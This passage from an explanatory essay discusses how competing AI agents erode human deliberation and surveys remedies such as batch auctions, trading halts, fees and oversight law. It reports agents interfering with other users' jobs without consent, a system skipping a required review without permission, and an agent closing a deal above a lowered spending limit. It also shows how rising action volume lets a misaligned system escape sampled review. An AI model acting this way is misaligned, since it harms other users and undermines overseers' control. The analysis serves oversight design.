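One expert in the Delphi study called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Competition can make a misaligned system harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer can check 100 randomly chosen actions a day, and a faulty system takes five harmful actions a day. If all systems together take 1,000 actions a day, the reviewer has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If competition pushes the total to 100,000, the chance falls to 0.5%, even though the faulty system still takes only five harmful actions a day.

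Competition can also reward behaviour that users would object to. When agents shared an AI budget, those built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. A manager who looked only at total value might choose the more aggressive agents, which is the kind of selection Hendrycks warns about. The researchers used an AI model to judge consent and did not check its judgements against people's, so the exact counts are uncertain.

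Finally, one misaligned system can start a race that continues after the system is repaired. In the version of the storm example where reacting alone brings only 2.5 points, two agencies that trust each other both review. If A's system begins to skip the review without permission, B's faithful system will recommend reacting, because B then gets 2 points for reacting and 1 for reviewing. If A later repairs its system while B is still reacting, A's best choice is to react too, and both agencies stay at 2 points. An investigator arriving then would find two faithful systems and conclude that misalignment had played no part. To find the original cause, the investigator would need dated records of when each agency stopped reviewing. To end the harm, both agencies would have to start reviewing again at the same time.

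## Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on whether people lose influence through pre-emption, overload or delegation under pressure. Neither travel agency can make the other resume its reviews, but airlines could slow both down by holding every rebooking request for 20 minutes before assigning seats. A delay would not help a school board with four thousand letters, because its problem is volume.

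### Removing the prize for speed

Stock exchanges usually match orders one at a time, as they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price.

Suppose a seller offers 1,000 shares at $10.00, and news makes each one worth $10.05. On an ordinary exchange, the first trader to react buys them all and gains $50. A rival a millionth of a second slower gets nothing, so both have a reason to buy faster equipment. In a batch auction, both orders usually arrive before the same deadline and the higher bid wins. Each trader has a reason to outbid the other, which pushes the price close to $10.05, so most of the $50 goes to the seller.

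The extra microsecond matters only if the faster order makes the deadline and the slower one misses it. A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so this happens about once in 100,000 races. With 1,000 such races a day, being a microsecond faster is worth $50,000 a day on the ordinary exchange and about 50 cents a day with batch auctions.

The same calculation works for other head starts and intervals, including those in the market for rented flats.

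| Who is slower | By how much | Time between deadlines | How often this decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading firm | 1 microsecond | 0.1 seconds | 1 in 100,000 |
| A trading firm | 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 1 in 100 |
| A tenant's AI agent | 1 minute | 1 week | 1 in 10,080 |
| A family deciding together | 2 days | 1 week | 2 in 7 |

The family misses the deadline for every flat listed in the last two days of the week. A landlord can prevent this by giving each flat its own seven-day window, starting when it is listed. Holding an auction every tenth of a second ends a costly race between machines but gives people no time to think. To protect deliberation, the window must be longer than people need to decide.

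Budish and colleagues supported their proposal with prices for a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that track the same share index. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of a profitable gap between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per gap hardly changed. Because faster trading had not eliminated this profit, the finding suggests that it came from the design of the market.

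There is less evidence on how the auctions themselves perform. A large market can work this way. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim later argued that exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. The remedy is failing if firms keep spending heavily on speed or if trading moves to exchanges without batches.

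### Pausing the action

A trading halt stops a market for a set time after a large price move. At most times of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. The halt can break a feedback loop between programs, as the five-second futures pause did in 2010, and it gives people time to call one another and check the news.

The US market halted four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A working group of the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading. But the exchanges were judging their own safeguard, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without it.

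A halt can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it, which drives the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that a halt rule can make prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

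China's experience in January 2016 fits this model. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the market hit both thresholds. On 7 January it hit both again, after less than 15 minutes of trading in total, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to act quickly. In the US, the next threshold after 7% is 13%, so prices can fall further before the next halt. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so the episode does not show how much the rule added to the fall. The US working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020.

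Halts can also disrupt linked markets. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so halting some securities made others harder to price. A halt may be badly designed if orders speed up as prices near the threshold, or if prices start falling again as soon as trading restarts.

### Deciding beforehand

A trading halt lets slow deliberation govern fast events, because regulators debate the rule beforehand. But they must know what to prepare for. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an emergency kill-switch needs triggers specified in advance, and that specifying them is often impossible for agents in new situations. A partial solution is to base the trigger on the harm rather than its cause, as trading halts do. The 7% rule worked in 2020 even though its designers had not planned for a pandemic. But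 this approach requires a harm that a machine can measure quickly, which rules out cases such as a bus timetable that sends children over a dangerous crossing.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a dangerous surge occurs on one day in 1,000. A trigger that catches 95% of such days, and goes off by mistake on 1% of ordinary days, will go off about 11 times in 1,000 days, and only about one of those alarms will be real. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is a 15-minute pause, but not if it cancels everyone's bookings. An automatic rule is therefore safest when it stops events briefly and lets people decide what to do next.

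An agent can also act on a rule that has since changed. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The researchers recommend that agents seek confirmation before committing to a deal, and that marketplaces add a clearance period in which people can still cancel.

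Clearance periods reopen settled matters, which is what people need after a pre-emption. However, free cancellation also lets AI assistants reserve every table in town. A restaurant could prevent this by asking for a deposit or limiting each customer to one table per evening. A clearance period is failing if most agreements end in cancellation, or if nobody uses it to change anything.

### Fees, caps and better forms

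Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses to agentic flooding into those that suppress demand and those that increase capacity. Each strategy has two main forms, not counting hiring more staff.

| Response | Examples | How soon it can work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, caps, in-person appointments | Quickly, even during a surge | Keeps out people with less money or digital skill |
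| Reduce the benefit of applying | Smaller payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed applications | Usually after new legislation | May defeat the purpose of the service |
| Redesign the service | Structured forms, identity checks, payments that need no application | Often after years | High initial spending |
| Process cases with AI | Sorting, standard letters, routine decisions | Sooner for single steps than for whole cases | Legal limits, dependence on suppliers, unclear responsibility |

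Governments explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of the 84 cases in the dataset. They added friction in 14 cases and made small design changes in 13. For example, Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation, and a Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests.

Schmitz and colleagues expect such responses to stop most flooding, because similar measures worked against earlier surges such as mass comment campaigns. They did not measure whether the responses in their own dataset worked. Their forecast is plausible, since a high enough fee will shrink almost any queue, but the shorter queue may still leave out people the office should hear from.

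Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, of which 4,000 are valid. After it introduces a fee, it receives 5,000, of which 2,000 are valid. The fee clears the backlog, but it also deters 2,000 people with valid applications. The success rate stays at 40%, so the fee deterred valid and invalid applications in equal proportion. A fee that deterred mainly invalid applications would have raised the success rate.

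A refund can make a fee fairer. If a successful claim is worth £200 and applying costs £50, an applicant who considers only the money will apply if the chance of success is above 25%. If the office returns the fee to everyone who wins, the figure is 20%, because

200p > 50(1 − p)

when p, the chance of success, is above 0.2. Weak claims still don't pay, and people with valid claims keep the full £200. But they must have £50 to begin with. Charging only the losers would solve that problem, although people who cannot afford to lose £50 might still stay away. Some places also forbid fees for welfare applications.

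Other kinds of friction fail in different ways. A cap on how many letters each person can submit doesn't help when a thousand people send one each. It also doesn't make the letters shorter, which requires a page limit or a structured form. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, no longer reliably identify people.

Because redesign is slow, Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a surge by checking which services are most exposed, adding digital identity checks to those services, and finding out which responses are legal. Identity checks let governments enforce a limit per person and fill in known details automatically, which can reduce work for both applicants and staff. Governments would still need to offer people without a digital identity another way to apply.

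### A conference limits its authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying several kinds of friction. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, according to STOC 2027's *Explaining the New Policies*. The programme committee, which selects papers, feared it could no longer discuss submissions properly and some speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own work.

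The committee's 99 members voted for new rules after what the committee calls intense debates. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. The conference publishes every submission with its authors' names, and at least one author must explain the work in a video. Under STOC 2027's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author. The author may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk.

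STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of STOC 2027 submissions showed 1,665. The final number may be lower because the conference treats any paper without a video as withdrawn.

STOC submissions roughly doubled despite the cap of five papers per author, exceeding the forecast. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, though the comparison is rough because STOC's deadline came later, when better AI tools were available. Still, the cap affects only the most prolific authors, and two thousand people could each submit one paper without reaching it. If three committee members read every paper, each member would have to read about 50 papers instead of 24.

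The video requirement is better targeted than the cap. An author who understands a proof can record a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't must first learn the proof or bluff for 20 minutes. A fee costs both authors the same. Watching every video once would take the committee about 700 hours, or seven per member, but reviewers can watch only the videos for papers they doubt.

These measures also have drawbacks for honest authors. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which could penalise nervous speakers and those less fluent in English. STOC 2027's *Call for Papers* lets authors request exceptions. An author could also read out an AI-written script without understanding it. Public names make authors answerable for their work, but they also let reviewers favour famous researchers.

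Publishing the submissions also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. The committee expects them to use AI to support their judgement, not replace it, but this would be difficult with 50 papers per reader. The rules will have failed if reviews become superficial or speakers at the June 2027 conference cannot answer questions. The committee describes the rules as experiments and plans to revise them.

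CVPR, a large computer vision conference, has a rule that directly addresses reviewing capacity. Its 2027 *Author Guidelines* allow each author to submit up to 25 papers, but only one of them may lack an author qualified to review for the conference. Most extra papers therefore come with a possible extra reviewer. But newcomers who work only with other newcomers can submit just one paper. A planning office could not copy this rule, because the people who object to a building can't decide the application.

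### AI that helps people deliberate

People under pressure to delegate may be able to hand over the paperwork while still making the decision themselves. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested in 2024, is an early example. One model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The group then sees and criticises only the statement with the best predicted support.

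The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This is only a modest success, because the mediators were other participants and not professionals. But it shows that software can do some of the drafting while people still supply the opinions and judge the result.

Governments have since used AI on a larger scale. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use issue, according to Weinberg (2026) in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. California used similar tools to consult residents on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. These examples show that officials can collect and sort far more opinions than before, but not that they made better decisions.

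Automatic summaries can leave out uncommon views, as in the school board example. Weinberg recommends that governments reject any tool that is worse than human readers at preserving them.

A city could test this by adding 50 known objections to a set of old comments and having both the software and a team of readers summarize the set. If the readers' summary contains 40 of the objections and the software's contains 25, the city should not buy the software. Weinberg also suggests showing participants how the software classified their comments, so that they can correct mistakes. Many public bodies lack the staff to run such checks, and the article describes this shortage as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

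Faster analysis can also shorten discussion. Suppose AI reduces the time a council needs for reading comments from six weeks to one. The council could use the five weeks saved to publish the main arguments and ask residents to respond. If it decides five weeks sooner instead, the public gains only an earlier decision. An observer can check for this problem by measuring how long people discuss a proposal after the analysis and how often the discussion changes it.

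### Representatives that act at machine speed

*Full-Stack Alignment* goes further by proposing AI representatives that would negotiate for the public without asking people about each decision. It imagines a company planning a project that will displace many people, whose AI system obtains the permits before those people can respond. Representatives with detailed models of their values could negotiate limits on the project in real time. The paper argues that countries that rely on decisions made at human speed could struggle to compete.

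Moral graph elicitation is one existing method for building such a model. A chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when facing a difficult choice. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular situation, and software combines their judgements into a map. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence about the map, but the trial did not test a representative that uses it to negotiate.

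Whether AI representatives would preserve deliberation depends on which part of it matters in a given case. A representative could weigh reasons quickly and record them for later inspection. It could not learn about a problem nobody had mentioned, such as a blocked drain, and the people it represents would not change their own minds while it negotiated. The paper acknowledges that representatives lack accountability if they merely extrapolate from people's past preferences, and suggests that models of people's underlying values could do better.

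An AI representative is therefore closer to a flexible rule written in advance than to a public meeting. It would carry out the results of earlier deliberation, but would replace deliberation if people stopped meeting to update those results. A government could check for this by asking a citizens' panel to deliberate on a random sample of the representative's decisions. If the panel would have decided one in twenty differently, a representative that makes 1,000 decisions a day would make about 50 that the panel would not have made. Those might be harmless, or they might all affect the same small group.

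When a decision can wait, delaying it is often simpler than having AI systems represent the people it affects. For example, a law could make every permit for a large project provisional until a 60-day consultation ends, which would give residents time to speak for themselves. AI representatives are worth considering mainly where waiting would do serious harm, such as when a power grid is about to fail.

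### Slowing down together

A business that slows down alone may lose customers to its faster rivals, as the storm example showed. According to Reid and colleagues, a company can require human approval for its own agents' large purchases, although this slows purchases somewhat. But mandatory delays between a decision and a transaction, and automatic pauses when many agents act alike, have to be part of the shared marketplace. No authority can impose them on everybody on the open internet.

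Enforcement is simplest if the marketplace applies the delay itself. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays each one by 350 microseconds, so nobody has to inspect the traders' computers. Airlines could likewise hold all rebooking requests for 20 minutes, whatever software the agencies used. The delay would fail if agencies found another way to buy the seats.

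A rule that requires review is harder to enforce than one that requires waiting, because an agency's system can decide at once and then sit idle for 20 minutes. Inspectors would need to know which company each agent acts for and when it received, changed and sent each plan. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identity checks, logs that reveal tampering, and records that each company signs electronically. They note that a signature commits the company to a record but does not prove that the record is true. Inspectors could also plant test cases, such as a passenger with an urgent medical need, to see whether the reviewers notice.

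Any shared limit also prevents some useful speed. If a flight with ten empty seats leaves in 15 minutes, a 20-minute hold on bookings means those seats stay empty. The airline could exempt flights that leave within the hour, although the agencies would then race for those seats. In other settings the loss would be more serious. People want banks to block stolen cards immediately, and attackers wouldn't wait while a software patch was delayed. Delays make the most sense for actions that take something scarce from others or that can't be undone, and the least sense for defences against an opponent who won't wait.

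### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. In 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Even then, the duties may not fit fast agents well. "Regulating AI Agents" argues that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and reverse its actions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the systems and suspend them if serious risks arise. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige these organisations to carry out the oversight measures that the provider designed. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk category, which covers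 uses such as hiring, education and the administration of justice. In one study of 106 AI uses, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

Some older laws already apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and in many cases gives that person a right to human intervention. This protects someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but not a diner who finds every restaurant full.

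EU rules on algorithmic trading are better suited to fast systems. Since 2018 they have required trading firms to set limits in advance, monitor trading in real time with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The rules do not require a person to approve each trade, which would be impossible at that speed.

All these duties fall on individual firms, so they cannot by themselves end a race. Each travel agency could employ a trained overseer with a working stop button, but neither overseer would have much reason to press it while the other agency kept booking.
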